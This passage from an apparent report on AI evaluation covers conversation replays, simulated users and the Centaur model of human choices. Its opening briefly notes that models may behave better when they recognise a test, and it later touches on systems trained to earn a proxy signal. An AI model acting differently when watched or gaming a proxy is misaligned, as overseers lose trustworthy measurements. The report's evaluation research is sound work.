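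Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. When a language model classified conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and a similarly small share of replays.

Real conversations go out of date as people find new uses for AI. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. That is surprisingly good for data two to three years old, so outside researchers can do useful tests without a company's private logs. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six misbehaviours most closely connected with agents' work than for the others. About two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so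 the sample contained little that resembled a long task. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single release than from one release to the next, which favours using the newest logs.

Privacy rules and technical limits exclude some kinds of use from the data. OpenAI's ChatGPT replays left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve its models. The replays therefore can't be used to test how a model handles an uploaded document. OpenAI also removed identifying details, which protects users but makes it harder to test how a model handles someone's address or medical history.

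Replaying old conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate with weights. That wouldn't help if the danger comes from an ability only the new model has, because old conversations may never call for it.

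### Simulated users

A replayed conversation can't continue past the new answer, because the user's next message was a reply to the old one. To test a longer conversation without real people, a developer needs a model that plays the user. The simplest approach is to give an ordinary language model a goal and tell it to act as a customer. Another is to train a model on the human side of chat logs. UserLM-8b was trained this way on WildChat.

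In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested whether 24 simulators show the same range of behaviour as real people. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and gave it to a simulator. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, for example how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

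| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| HumanLM-opinion, also trained to simulate people | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users far more than real users differed from one another. UserLM-8b matched real users' writing most closely despite its small size, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A combination of two simulators that behaved differently matched real users better than either did alone.

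Differences between simulated and real users matter most when they change the result of a test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier by giving order numbers and email addresses at the start, staying polite and rarely complaining. Short messages made up 29% of those from people and 1% of those from GPT-4o.

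The specialised simulators did badly here. On a combined index from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, the best general-purpose model scored 76.0, UserLM-8b 62.0 and HumanLM-opinion 46.9. Zhou and colleagues attribute the specialised simulators' low scores to difficulty in following role-play instructions, and UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. So a simulator that reproduces the habits in a chat log may still be unable to play a particular customer.

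Simulators also give unreliable ratings of the conversations they take part in. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for task success. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. Of the conversations that failed this check, people considered 71% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people were playing assigned roles, so customers with their own money at stake might differ further from the simulators.

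Training may narrow the gap between simulated and human behaviour. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a small model called DITTO with written criticism. DITTO attempts a task, a language model explains what was unconvincing, and DITTO tries again. Training then reinforces the better attempts, so DITTO needs no criticism when in use. Its average score across ten tests of human-like behaviour rose from 0.53 to 0.73, above GPT-5.4's 0.66. Because the criticism came from a language model, DITTO may partly have learned to seem human to another model. A comparison like Zhou's would show whether agents succeed with DITTO as often as they do with people.

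### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) had the broader aim of predicting what people do in any psychology experiment that can be written as text. They collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as memory, gambling and learning from rewards. They then described each experiment in words and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the people's responses.

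The evaluation of Centaur measured how well it predicted the choices of the tenth of participants kept out of its training. On average, its fit was equivalent to assigning a 64% probability to the choice a person actually made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama before this training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it predicted choices in some kinds of experiment that it had not trained on. The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each individual instead of using them to predict the choices of new people.

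Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. Someone might choose the first option for 55 rounds, then the second for the next 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only once. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches from the first option, even after the odds swap.

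When Centaur played this game by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the extra training adapted better, but was worse at predicting single choices. The two groups disagree about another gambling game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur won about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues did not find that it explored more when more rounds were left. A simulator can therefore match people on one summary of their behaviour and miss the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

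Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses a task's instructions to predict people's choices. In the four tasks on which it had done best, they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four, and on two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. It did best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them, but much of its accuracy seems to come from patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate. This is a serious weakness in a simulator, because a developer may want to know how people would react to a change in the instructions.

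*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. This objection matters for psychology, but less for product testing, where a simulated user only has to behave like a real one.

Centaur's training data also don't link the same person's behaviour across experiments, so the model can't learn, for example, that someone who is cautious with money is also slow to trust strangers. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several of 12 tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. The new model outperformed Centaur on new participants in every category, though by small margins.

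The best evidence in Centaur's favour comes from Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They had language models invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to decide between the theories, and run those experiments on Centaur alone. They then tested the better of the two final theories against ten experiments with real people. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories. Theories developed using those ten experiments had an error of 0.018.

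Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator needs less accuracy to choose between theories than to measure behaviour exactly. The same applies to product tests. Simulated customers that raise every agent's success rate by about ten points can still show which of two agents is better. The researchers recommend switching to real people when the theories make similar predictions or when the experiments move away from the simulator's training data. A developer may therefore be able to use a simulator to reject a clearly worse version, but not to choose between two that score 71% and 73%.

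### Choosing and checking a measure

Evaluation should start with an outcome that matters to the user. For an assistant that helps with train tickets, this could be whether a refund arrived within a month. The outcome may be slow or expensive to record, which is why evaluators use a trace instead.

The developer then has to check that the trace predicts the outcome, using a sample in which both are known. The check has to compare versions of the system as well as users. Users who copy an answer may get refunds more often because their cases were simpler, even if the version that leads to the most copying leads to the fewest refunds. Agreement across two or three versions could be luck, so the developer should repeat the check as new versions appear, especially after training on the trace. Meta's predictor of heart reactions, for instance, had proved accurate only for versions not trained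 to earn hearts.

Next, the developer should look at each group of users separately, because an average can hide harm to a small group, such as the vulnerable users in the therapy simulation. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a test with 1,000 users on each version includes only about 100 people from that group per version. If the group's success rate is 60%, this is enough to detect a fall of 20 percentage points but probably not one of 10. The developer may therefore have to recruit more people from small groups. Simulated users are a poor substitute for these people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst.

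Some groups may also leave the trace less often than others. If older users rarely copy text, for example, the developer needs to estimate a separate propensity to copy for them.

Finally, the developer needs to measure what users can't see or don't react to. Experts can check a sample of answers against the refund rules, and a security scan can find faults in code that users accepted. Replays can reveal misbehaviour that nobody complained about. A short survey can reach some of the people who left without reacting.
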